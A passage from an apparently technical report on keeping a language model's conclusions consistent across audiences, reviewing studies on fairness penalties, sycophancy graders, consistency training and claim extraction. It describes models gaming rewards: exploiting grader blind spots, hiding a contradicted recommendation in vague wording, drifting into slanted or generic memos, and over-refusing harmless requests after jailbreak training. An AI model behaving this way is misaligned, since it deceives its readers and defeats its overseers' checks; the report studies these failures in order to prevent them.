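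| Reward expectation matching | Identity or diversity themes for one group only, and changes of substance |
| Transformed version | Mostly disclaimers and uninvited comments, with few changes of substance |

One of the response-matching samples shows that the average divergence can be small even when two replies differ in substance. Asked about the role of a male change-management executive, the model described an ordinary management job, but for a female executive it built the job around gender inclusion. The average divergence between the next-token predictions was only 0.007, because most tokens in a reply are easy to predict from the ones before, whoever the reader is. A recommendation can depend on one token in several hundred, so the "not" in "should not buy" would barely change the average.

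The example closest to stance drift is a sample from reward symmetrization in which a man and a woman each ask for an explanation of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. The man gets a list of circumstances that suit each type. The woman is told that women's lower average incomes and career breaks make a fixed rate the safer choice. The judges still gave this pair 68.75 out of 100, which is the lower of the two replies' average scores.

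This leniency is easier to understand because each judge read only one reply and had to imagine the one for the other group. The judges' agreement beyond chance was also only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26 on invariant pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than any single score because it uses averages over many pairs. For a drift penalty, though, the obvious improvement is to show the judge both replies.

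Multiple-choice tests were even less informative. Response matching did well on them but fell behind in free text, and even ordinary GRPO looked unbiased on BBQ, a standard test of stereotyping. If the council checked its model by asking for a one-word verdict for each audience, the answers could match even if the model writes conflicting memos.

Every objective slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Training with reward expectation matching still left the model with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than it started with. When the researchers mixed other kinds of prompt into the training, the gap under the two objectives they tried ended as large as under ordinary GRPO, although the judges still preferred the free-text replies. Doubling the penalty weight α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered general quality, accuracy on the equal-treatment questions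 and the judges' scores.

The researchers attribute the bias to a reward that is sensitive to demographics. The corrections counteract that reward but don't replace it. A tailoring score would probably create a stronger incentive for bias, because it is designed to depend on the reader.

### Opposite memos with equal scores

A more basic problem with matching average rewards across audiences is that very different replies can earn the same score. If a reward model scores only the relevant behaviour, identical behaviour towards two groups gives identical average scores, but the averages can also match when the behaviour differs.

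Suppose a memo scores 0.9 when it makes the recommendation its reader hoped for, and 0.7 when it recommends buying to the taxpayers' association. The memos in pair 2, which make opposite recommendations, then score 0.9 each, so their penalty is ½(0.9 − 0.9)² = 0. The faithful memos in pair 1 score 0.7 and 0.9, so they receive the larger penalty, ½(0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.02.

During training, the penalty would encourage the drift. In the earlier example, two of the association's four memos favour buying and score 0.7, and the other two oppose it and score 0.9. If all four clean-air memos score 0.9, the association's group has the lower average, so the correction adds reward to that group's best-scoring memos, which are the two that recommend against buying. Comparing the whole spread of scores instead of only the averages would not help, because two groups of memos with opposite recommendations can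 have identical spreads.

The danger was smaller in Demir and colleagues' experiment because the reward model scored general quality and was not designed to reward pleasing men or women. The danger grows as the reward depends more on what each audience wants.

Other single-number measures have the same flaw. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) used GRPO to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's job and investment recommendations more consistent. The prompts came in pairs that differed in details such as whether the user was a boy or a girl. The rewards favoured replies that were informative, and equally so for both users, as measured by entropy, which depends on how varied and unpredictable a text is. Variability fell compared with the untrained model. But a memo against the buses can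 contain as much information as a memo for them, so equal entropy would not show that the two groups had received the same advice.

### Why swapping words is not enough

The transformed objective could in principle detect memos with opposite conclusions. It would rewrite the association's memos for the clean-air group and compare their scores with those of the clean-air group's own memos, all under the clean-air prompt. A memo that still opposed the purchase after rewriting would score badly, and the gap in scores would reveal the opposite conclusion. A faithful memo would score about as well as the original clean-air version. This works only if τ changes the framing and leaves the conclusion alone.

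For race and gender, τ swaps words from a list, such as "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", or "black" and "white". It uses the neighbouring words to choose between "him" and "his" when replacing "her", and it skips quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday". Applying it twice restores the original text. Even here it is imperfect, because it leaves names unchanged and swaps words that refer to somebody other than the person in question.

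No such list exists for the bus memo. The association's version opens by weighing £3m more now against £4m saved over 12 years, and no term about clean air means the same thing as a saving. Replacing "your members' money" with "your members' health" would make a sound argument nonsensical. To suit the new reader, a rewriter would have to write another memo that opens with different facts, and reconsider how much space each fact gets.

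A language model could do that, but it might soften a firm "do not buy" into "there are concerns", which would hide the drift that the penalty was meant to find, or strengthen a cautious recommendation, which would create drift that wasn't there. Demir and colleagues chose fixed rules because τ has to run on every sampled reply, which would take a lot of compute with a language model, and because a model might introduce demographic changes of its own. A rewriter like the one Isley and colleagues used for moral advice might be reliable enough for comparing verdicts but not for comparing confidence.

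The designer cannot omit τ either. Without it, the association's money-led memo would lose marks under the clean-air prompt for being about money, so the penalty would punish the tailoring that T is supposed to reward.

### Comparing with a fresh reply

A different approach is to rewrite the prompt and let the model answer again. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Constitutions to Control*, as part of a larger project that turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a scoring rubric. Their reward is a weighted sum of 89 separately graded criteria. A grader can judge most of these from the reply alone, but not sycophancy, because praise for a poem may be flattery or deserved.

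For sycophancy, the grader works in stages:

1. It writes an altered prompt without the signals of what the user wants to hear. The poem itself stays exactly as it was. The instructions forbid turning the user's opinion into its opposite, so "I really like this poem, what do you think?" becomes a neutral request for feedback.
2. A fresh copy of the model being graded, with no memory of the original conversation, answers the altered prompt.
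3. The grader compares the substance of the two replies. It records whether the original moved towards the user's wishes or away from them, and how far.

| Size of shift | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No meaningful difference |
| 1 | Different emphasis, same verdict |
| 2 | A rating moves, or concerns appear or disappear |
| 3 | The overall verdict or recommendation differs |
| 4 | A wholesale change |

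The grader must ignore wording, organisation, tone, warmth, length and level of detail, which are most of what a tailored text should vary. It must also not guess why the replies differ, because the method relies on chance differences averaging out over many comparisons.

The scores enter the reward as

r′ = r₀ − βσ(g_towards + g_away)

where r₀ is the reward before the change, β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is the spread of r₀ among the candidate replies. The two g terms measure movement towards the user's wishes and away from them. If the penalty covered only agreement, a model could escape it by contradicting everyone.

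For audiences, the fresh reply would be a memo written for no particular reader. Comparing each tailored memo with this neutral memo would show which one's conclusion had shifted, whereas comparing the two tailored memos directly shows only that they differ. It would also detect a shift that both share, such as both stating 90% confidence when the neutral memo states 70%. The neutral memo is used only for comparison here, unlike in methods that train the model to reproduce the neutral reply.

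Gaebler and colleagues tested the penalty on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models rated poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after the user had said they liked or disliked the work. Since the work was the same both times, any average difference between the ratings measures the effect of the user's opinion. Increasing the penalty substantially reduced this gap in all three models, and it also did so for written arguments, which the researchers had kept out of training. At the stronger settings, the gap was smaller than in the existing comparison models. Scores on a standard knowledge test showed no consistent decline.

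Before adding the penalty, the researchers fitted the original weights to each model's own rankings of replies, which the model made with access to the full constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet Gemma's fitted weight rewarded it, while Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A judge that supplies T could have a similar leaning even if its instructions forbid one, and nobody would see it in a single overall score.

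Some of the gap remained even at the strongest penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two replies the better score, a larger β favors that reply more strongly. Averaging several gradings should reduce the error but would cost more.

The larger limitation is that the model learned only from a fixed set of replies. For each text, it first wrote candidate reviews, one to justify each rating from 1 to 5, and then learned to imitate the candidate with the highest reward. This cleanly isolates the effect of the penalty, but it gives the model no opportunity to find a new kind of reply that gets past the grader. Under GRPO, the model writes new replies at every step, and training reinforces any that combine a good score with undetected drift. Gaebler and colleagues' result is good evidence that a counterfactual grader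 can pick out less sycophantic replies from a given set, but they leave open whether their reward would still work when a model is trained directly on the grader's scores.

### Scoring the four pairs

The bus memo suggests where that pressure would lead. In the simplest penalty, D is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 otherwise, and λ stays at 0.2. The tailoring scores below are invented, on the assumption that readers like outright agreement best, then a favourable slant, then a balanced memo, and a memo without a recommendation least.

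| Pair | T, averaged over the two readers | D | R = T − 0.2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2. Opposite recommendations | 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4. No commitment | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The penalty moves pair 2 from first place to last, as intended. But pair 3 now ranks first, and raising λ would not change that, because D is zero for pairs 1, 3 and 4.

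Grading each memo against a fresh reply, written for no particular reader, would do somewhat better. If that reply recommends buying at 70%, the association's memo in pair 2 would score a shift of 3 and the clean-air memo 0. Both memos in pair 4 should also score 3, because neither makes the recommendation. That would stop working if the model learned to avoid commitment for every reader, because the fresh reply would be equally evasive. Each memo in pair 3 could score 1, but the grader is also instructed not to treat a slightly different emphasis with the same verdict as meaningful, so each might well score 0.

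In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe more generally how correcting a reward for one bias, such as a preference for length or sycophancy, can shift the optimisation onto other features that correlate with it. They trace the problem to a mismatch between the replies used to test a correction and the replies the model produces once it trains against that correction. In the bus example, the verdict penalty would work perfectly on a test set of faithful pairs and opposite pairs, but training would move the model towards slanted memos that the test set did not contain.

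## Does the penalty teach a model to ignore its audience?

A model can bring the drift penalty to zero by sending both groups the same memo, such as one that recommends buying the buses, states 70% confidence, and lists the six facts. Because the texts are identical, every measure of D that compares them directly gives a perfect score, even though the council asked for a memo suited to each group.

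*Consistency training* provides the closest evidence on whether the penalty would teach a model to ignore its audience. It teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a cue the same way it answers that prompt without the cue. A *cue* is text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B".

### Training a model to disregard a cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version that works on the model's output:

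1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, suggesting an option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded reply to the question with the cue.

None of these steps requires the correct answer, which would make the method attractive for something like the bus memo.

Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the prompt suggested it. Training reduced this effect to 3 points on new tasks, a fall of 86%. The average effect of eight other biases not covered in training fell from 43 to 27 points, or 37%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without cues reduced that average only to 38 points. The model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list hardly changed. Chua and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt contains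 no explicit biasing text that the model could learn to ignore.

The researchers chose the training suggestions at random, so some were correct, but every test suggestion was wrong. A model that had learned to ignore all suggestions would therefore score as well on the test as one that had learned to judge them.

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. It minimises

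average over layers and tokens of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before training. The average covers only the tokens after the cue, which both prompts share. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally, with little sign of harm to general knowledge.

Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output version cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked dangerous. They expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would fix this, but warn that models might "mis-generalize by ignoring too much information".

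### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested that worry in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods. The first two are the output and activation versions above. The third matches attention, which is how strongly each part of the network draws on each earlier token. The fourth, *rate matching*, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer.

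All four methods made the models more resistant to wrong suggestions. Before training, Llama followed a wrong suggestion 55.5% of the time on new questions that it could answer correctly unaided. After training, this fell to between 4.2% (rate matching) and 35.0% (the output version).

To see what happened to correct suggestions, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training. They suggested the right answer in one prompt and another wrong answer in the other. The table gives the share of questions on which the model followed the suggestion, before and after training:

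| What the training matches | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Answer rates | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row.

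A broader comparison used 400 questions, with six wordings and four positions for the cue. The researchers measured how often models followed wrong cues on questions they could answer and correct cues on questions they could not. They would have called a method selective if following of correct cues fell by at most half as much as following of wrong ones. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct cues was 1.10 to 1.36 times the drop for wrong ones. The exception was Llama with the output version, where the ratio was 3.55, mainly because that training reduced the following of wrong cues by only 4 points.

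Ratios above 1 make the result look slightly worse than it is, because the models followed correct cues more often to begin with, so that rate had more room to drop. When each drop is divided by its starting rate, the seven ratios range from 0.84 to 1.06, still well above 0.5. These ratios come from exploratory analyses, but Gupta and colleagues had predicted in advance that every method would reduce how often the models followed correct cues, and this happened in every run on both models.

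Their explanation is that a model can minimise any of the four objectives by ignoring the cue. No term rewards the model for using a good suggestion. The training data also encouraged the model to ignore suggestions, since 80% of them were wrong. Even when a suggestion was right, the output version trained the model to repeat its own unaided answer, which often contradicted the suggestion. Gemma's unaided answers contradicted 144 of the 239 correct suggestions.

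Rate matching's reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a model can satisfy it perfectly by ignoring its audience and always answering D. Gupta and colleagues had to discard five of the seven learning rates they tried on Gemma because the model gave the same letter, or no readable answer, to at least 95% of the validation prompts. Their training setup differed from the method's inventors', so this failure may be less common elsewhere.

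The remaining errors passed through the same small set of attention heads that carried cues before training. When the researchers reset those heads to their state without the cue, 60% to 91% of the errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The training therefore seems to have reduced the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it.

### Can a model learn which cues to trust?

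Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by training on targets that depend on whether the cue is right. They kept the model's correct answers as targets, replaced wrong answers when the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. On Gemma, correct cues kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones, and the ratio was still 1.06.

This may be asking too much of the model. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so a model that could tell when it was true would often know the answer already. In the table above, the untrained models followed correct cues 58% to 66% of the time and wrong cues 56% to 59% of the time, so training could not have removed much ability to tell them apart.

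In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell pressure from evidence. After a model answered a question, the user either pushed a wrong answer without support or supplied a reference note with real evidence. The researchers then trained models to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure by 32.9 points, but it also made the model 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw the evidence. This damage is not inevitable, because on questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and improved the use of evidence by 9.6 points.

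After training on both kinds of case, Llama gave in 26.4 points less often on the fact-checking dataset than before training, and used evidence slightly more. But seven of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets still failed to improve on both measures. Ma and colleagues trained on preferred and rejected answers, with no penalty on differences between prompts, so their result shows that another kind of training can also make resistance too broad.

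### The effect depends on where the cue is

The effect of the methods that Gupta and colleagues tested also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. The methods removed between 72% and 97% of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions when the cue came before the question, as in training. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, the activation and attention versions removed less than 10%, and the output version made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before.

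Among cues that Llama had originally followed at similar rates, the activation version removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them, so the difference isn't explained by late cues tending to be stronger. Rate matching on Llama stayed the most effective, removing 61.5% of the effect at the end of the prompt. It also seemed to stay effective on Gemma, but mostly because the model had come to prefer answering D.

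Placing the training cues in all four positions made the output version work at the end of the prompt too. But on Llama it halved the effect at the start of the prompt, and it did not make the training selective on either model.

The audience can also be named in a system prompt, in the first line of a request, in a closing "this is for the taxpayers' association", or in the model's memory of earlier chats. If every counterfactual pair names the audience in the first line, the model might learn to ignore readers named there but still change its conclusion for readers named at the end. The pairs should therefore vary where the audience is named as well as who it is.

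### From a suggested answer to a reader

A model loses little by ignoring an unsupported suggested answer, but it needs information about its readers to write for them. A bare suggestion also gives no clue to whether it is right, while an audience description often states the facts that make it relevant, such as long rural routes.

The objectives also differ, because consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without the cue, while a good D compares only conclusions. Two well-tailored memos that both recommend the buses at 70% should get zero penalty, just as two identical memos would. The penalty alone favours neither pair, so the choice depends on the tailoring score T.

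The difficulty is that no real D is perfect, and its mistakes favour identical texts. A judge may mistake a change of wording for a change of conclusion, but it can hardly do so when the words are the same. This puts an upper limit on λ, because the faithful pair beats the generic pair only if

λ × (D_faithful − D_generic) < T_faithful − T_generic

Suppose, as before, that the faithful pair scores 0.80 for tailoring and the pair with opposite recommendations 0.90, and let the generic pair score 0.70. D is 1 for the opposite pair and 0 for the generic pair. The workable range for λ then depends on how harshly D treats faithful tailoring:

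| Type of measure | D for the faithful pair | To beat the opposite pair, λ must be | To beat the generic pair, λ must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares verdicts, with occasional errors | 0.1 | above 0.11 | below 1.00 |
| Compares whole texts | 0.6 | above 0.25 | below 0.17 |

A wide range of weights works with the first measure, but no weight works with the second, because any penalty strong enough to stop the drift also makes the generic memo the best choice. Although these numbers are invented, they show why a designer cannot simply raise λ to be safe.

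A separate tailoring score therefore addresses the worry about generic text, and the four consistency methods have nothing like it. But T protects the framing more than the conclusion. For the neighbouring council, long rural routes could reverse the verdict. A memo that opened with village bus stops and suited that council in every visible way might well score high on T, yet still recommend buying because the model had learned to give every audience the same verdict.

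### Applying the penalty only where answers should match

The second safeguard is to leave the penalty off when the audience should affect the answer. Demir and colleagues tried this by training on a mix of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no demographic group. They applied reward symmetrization or the transformed objective to the invariant pairs and the ordinary reward to everything else. They gave no extra reward when replies to a dependent pair differed, because correct replies can differ in many ways.

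The judges' scores for dependent replies fell during ordinary GRPO training, mostly because the replies used demographic information less judiciously and in a less suitable tone. Under both penalties, the scores stayed close to the starting model's. All the trained models used the information to about the same extent, and more than the starting model did. So in free text, penalizing the invariant pairs did not teach the model to ignore race and gender where they mattered.

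The results on multiple-choice questions were less reassuring. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently, as in the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. They found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on such questions. Demir and colleagues used 1,819 of the questions. On those that call for different treatment, ordinary GRPO and reward symmetrization gained accuracy during the mixed training, while the transformed objective stayed below both. But the transformed objective was the only one to keep its early accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

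One would expect this pattern from a model that tends to treat everyone alike, but it does not prove that the model has this tendency. Any such tendency was limited, since the same model's free-text replies held up. Demir and colleagues conclude that the models learned to tell the two kinds of case apart, which the free-text scores support better than the multiple-choice results.

### Catching a model that ignores everyone

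A test of drift needs cases where the right response is to change. Otherwise it rewards the wrong kind of success, as a measure of sycophancy called SWAY illustrates. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, ask a model the same questions twice, once with the user leaning towards an answer and once with the user leaning away from it. The score is

S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)]

where p₊ is the share of questions on which the model gives that answer when the user leans towards it, p₋ is the share when the user leans away, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of questions under the first condition and 40% under the second, S is about 0.30. If it says yes to everything, S is zero.

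Bhalla and Gligorić acknowledge that a model that ignored all user input would score low on S without being trustworthy or useful. They checked for this after prompting models to consider what they would answer if the user had leaned the other way, which brought S close to zero for most models. The answers were still a mix of yes and no, so the models weren't giving the same answer every time, but they could still have been ignoring the user's input. To test for that, the researchers added explicit evidence for or against a claim. Claude Sonnet, the only model they tested this way, still responded to the evidence.

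The bus memo would need a similar set of tests:

| Change to the prompt | What should happen to the framing | What should happen to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is the clean-air group instead of the taxpayers' association | Changes | Stays the same |
| The prompt names the reader in the last line instead of the first | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The question concerns a neighbouring council's fleet, with long rural routes | Changes | May reverse |
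| Both prompts include a quotation for £2m of extra depot costs | Reflects the new cost | Both memos reconsider it |

A model that sends everyone the same memo would keep its conclusion steady in the first two tests, but it would fail the first on framing and the third on both framing and conclusion. The fourth test would detect a model that had stopped responding to evidence, even if it still tailored its tone. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend testing correct and wrong cues on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for an ability to tell the cues apart.

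## What does comparing extracted claims catch, and what does it miss?

Claim extraction compares what the memos assert, so it doesn't have to penalise the differences in wording that faithful tailoring requires. "Electric buses save £4m in running costs over 12 years" is the same claim whether it comes first in the association's memo or fifth in the clean-air group's.

### From two memos to one score

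The comparison takes four steps:

1. A language model splits each memo into short statements that make sense on their own. "They cost £3m more but run more quietly" becomes two claims, each naming the buses.
2. The model looks for claims in the other memo on the same point.
3. It labels each match as entailment (the other memo supports the claim), contradiction, or neither.
4. A formula turns the labels into the drift penalty D.

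*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used prompts of this kind to check chatbots' answers against web pages. On 30 test cases, the model's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 93% of the time. But the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.167), so their majority view is an unreliable standard.

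The comparison has to check entailment in both directions, because a specific claim entails a vaguer one but not the reverse. Suppose the association's memo puts the extra purchase cost at £3m and the clean-air memo mentions only "a higher purchase cost". The £3m claim entails the vaguer one, so checking the clean-air memo's claims against the association's memo turns up no problem. The missing figure shows up only when the association's claims are checked against the clean-air memo.

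A score then needs a list of material claims, meaning those a reader would need in order to judge the recommendation. Each claim k has a weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The penalty has three terms:

D = αX + βO + γP

- X = Σ w_k over the claims on which the two memos contradict each other
- O = Σ w_k × ½ × (the number of memos that omit claim k)
- P = |p_a − p_b|, where p_a and p_b are the probabilities the two memos give to the same proposition

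The last four words matter in pair 2, where both memos state 70% confidence but in opposite verdicts. The probability that the council should buy is 0.7 in one memo and 0.3 in the other, so P is 0.4. If a memo gives no probability, P is zero and O has to measure any gap.

Suppose the recommendation in the bus memo has a weight of 0.4, each of the six facts has a weight of 0.1, and α, β and γ are all 1. The table adds two variants of the faithful pair. Its last column shows the results when the list of material claims is drawn from the two memos instead of fixed in advance.

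| Pair | X | O | P | D, fixed list | D, list from the memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, but the clean-air memo omits the winter range | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, but the clean-air memo states 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2. Opposite recommendations | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. No commitment | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

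Comparing extracted claims improves on comparing verdicts mainly by catching the two variants, both of which a verdict comparison would score zero. It would also catch a condition that appears in only one memo, such as redrawing the winter timetable first, if that condition were on the list. It still misses Pair 3, because a memo can be slanted without changing any of its claims. It also misses Pair 4 unless the list is fixed in advance, because a list drawn from the memos can't include a recommendation that neither makes.

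### What the extractor counts as a claim

Every entry in that table assumes that the extractor finds the recommendation and keeps its level of confidence. Whether it does depends on the prompt. Amani and colleagues define a claim broadly enough to include opinions and predictions, and they tell the model to preserve negation, uncertainty, quantities and modality (words such as "may" and "should"). From "The council should probably buy the buses if it can redraw the winter timetable", their prompt should produce a claim that keeps both the "probably" and the "if".

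Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, use a narrower set of claims. They check the AI summaries above Google's search results against the pages those summaries cite, so their prompt extracts only specific statements that evidence could show to be true or false. It leaves out advice, vague, speculative or subjective statements, and anything whose meaning stays ambiguous.

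That is sensible for checking facts, but it measures drift very badly. The two memos in pair 2 state the same six facts and differ only in their advice. The extractor drops the advice, so the lists are identical and D is zero, even though this is the clearest case of stance drift in the example. The extractor might keep the advice if a memo attributes it to someone, because the prompt keeps attributed statements such as "the council's engineers recommend buying". But then the penalty would depend on how the model phrased its recommendation, which the model controls.

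The same prompt would let an evasive text through. "There is a case on both sides" is too vague to extract, so a memo made up of such sentences would produce an empty list of claims, which can't contradict anything. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 summaries and left 80 out of the fact-check because they contained no extractable claims. Leaving them out does little harm in a measurement study, but a training reward that skipped such texts would encourage the model to write more of them.

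A broad prompt doesn't specify how to treat softened claims, however. Xu and colleagues use a separate label for claims that the sources support only in broader or less precise terms, but still count them as consistent. Under a similar rule, "70%" in one memo would match "on balance" in the other. It is safer to record each claim's probability and conditions in separate fields and have P compare the numbers. Unless the council asks for a percentage, somebody still has to decide what number "on balance" stands for.

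### How much the extractor loses

Two prompts meant to find factual claims can give very different results. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran two existing extraction methods on the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, using GPT-4.1 for both. One method found 90,797 claims across 79.0% of the conversations, and the other found 31,108 across 45.1%.

Surprisingly, the method designed to extract only verifiable claims found more claims than the other. People judged 64 of a sample of 100 claims from this method to be worth checking, compared with 40 of 100 from the other. Some of the conversations were creative writing or role play, where it is less clear what counts as a factual claim, so the gap between the methods might be smaller for policy memos. Still, a drift score of zero is weak evidence that the conclusion stayed the same if the extractor may have found no claims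 to compare.

In Xu and colleagues' test of their own extractor, two annotators compared 100 summaries with the 1,379 claims extracted from them. Only 24 claims were faulty, but the extractor had missed 273 facts, which gives a precision of 98% and a recall of 83%. It missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 summaries.

Even at 83% recall, extraction errors add up when two lists have to match. If an extractor missed 17% of the claims in each memo, independently, any given claim would be on only one of the two lists 28% of the time. A faithful pair of memos with seven material claims would then appear to have about two omissions. The extractor would mostly miss the same claims in two identical memos, so their lists would still match. This is another error that favours sending everyone the same text.

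Training would make the extractor's errors worse, because the model would learn wording that causes them. Suppose the extractor misses the association's recommendation in pair 2, perhaps because the model has written "members may feel that the case for waiting is the stronger one". The contradiction would then count only as a recommendation missing from one memo, and D would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With the tailoring scores used earlier and λ at 0.2, the opposite pair would earn 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86, more than the faithful pair's 0.80. GRPO would reinforce that wording, and the extractor's recall on new memos would drop below what the designers had measured before training.

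One fix is to penalise a missing recommendation as heavily as a contradicted one, so that there is no advantage in hiding it, but this only helps if the checker can detect that the recommendation is missing.

### Judges notice what is there

Language models are much worse at noticing a missing fact than at spotting a false statement. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes of the kind that software drafts from a recorded consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single known error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

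Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and each note. They differed in what they had to check, how they answered and how many times the researchers asked. The researchers measured how often each version scored the flawed note below its complete counterpart, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is a coin flip. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Two versions showed the same gap when the researchers ran them on a model from another company.

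Asking the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. Rewording the instructions, repeating the votes and searching automatically for better prompts also failed to produce a usable detector, at least when the judge had no room to reason. Fox and colleagues think this is because the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to examine.

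Their remedy is to reverse the question. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note contains each one. In one version, a separate step also grades how serious it would be to omit each fact, and the system flags a note if any critical fact is missing. A second version lists and checks the facts in a single prompt, with room for the model to reason.

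| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges, at a usable false-alarm rate | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

This is a clear improvement, but even the best method misses nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. When Fox and colleagues gave the ordinary judge the list but asked for one overall score, it achieved about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact. The system also works much like the process the researchers used to build their test, which may inflate its results, though a cruder per-fact method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well.

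Clinical notes are a harder case than the bus memo, because a consultation has around 38 facts and the memo has six, but the lesson about method should carry over. Asking a judge whether two memos "leave out anything important" is a weaker test than checking every claim in the association's memo against the clean-air memo, and then the reverse. In the claim-by-claim check, the judge looks for a specific fact that one memo states and the other may omit. If both memos omit a fact, only a fixed list of facts will catch it.

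### Deciding which claims are material

A fixed list has to be selective, or it will penalize tailoring. The association's memo might give the saving per household, and the clean-air memo might describe what diesel fumes do to children's lungs. Neither group needs the other's detail. If the list contained every claim in both memos, O would count each detail as an omission from the memo that left it out.

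Weighting claims by importance could separate these details from the facts that everyone needs, but people and models have to agree on the weights. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the grades matched barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric, agreement was higher, at 0.662, but for a different pair of models and a different set of details. For the bus memo, a rubric might define a critical fact as one that would change a reasonable councillor's vote.

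Even good weights can fail if the formula averages them. In the example above, leaving the £3m purchase cost out of the clean-air memo adds 0.05 to D, which lowers the reward by 0.01 when λ is 0.2. If the omission raised the average tailoring score by 0.02, training would favor it. Fox and colleagues had the same problem, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

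A drift penalty could use the same rule by setting D to 1 whenever either memo lacks a critical claim. The list of critical claims would have to stay short. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to moderately important facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

### What models learn when claims are the reward

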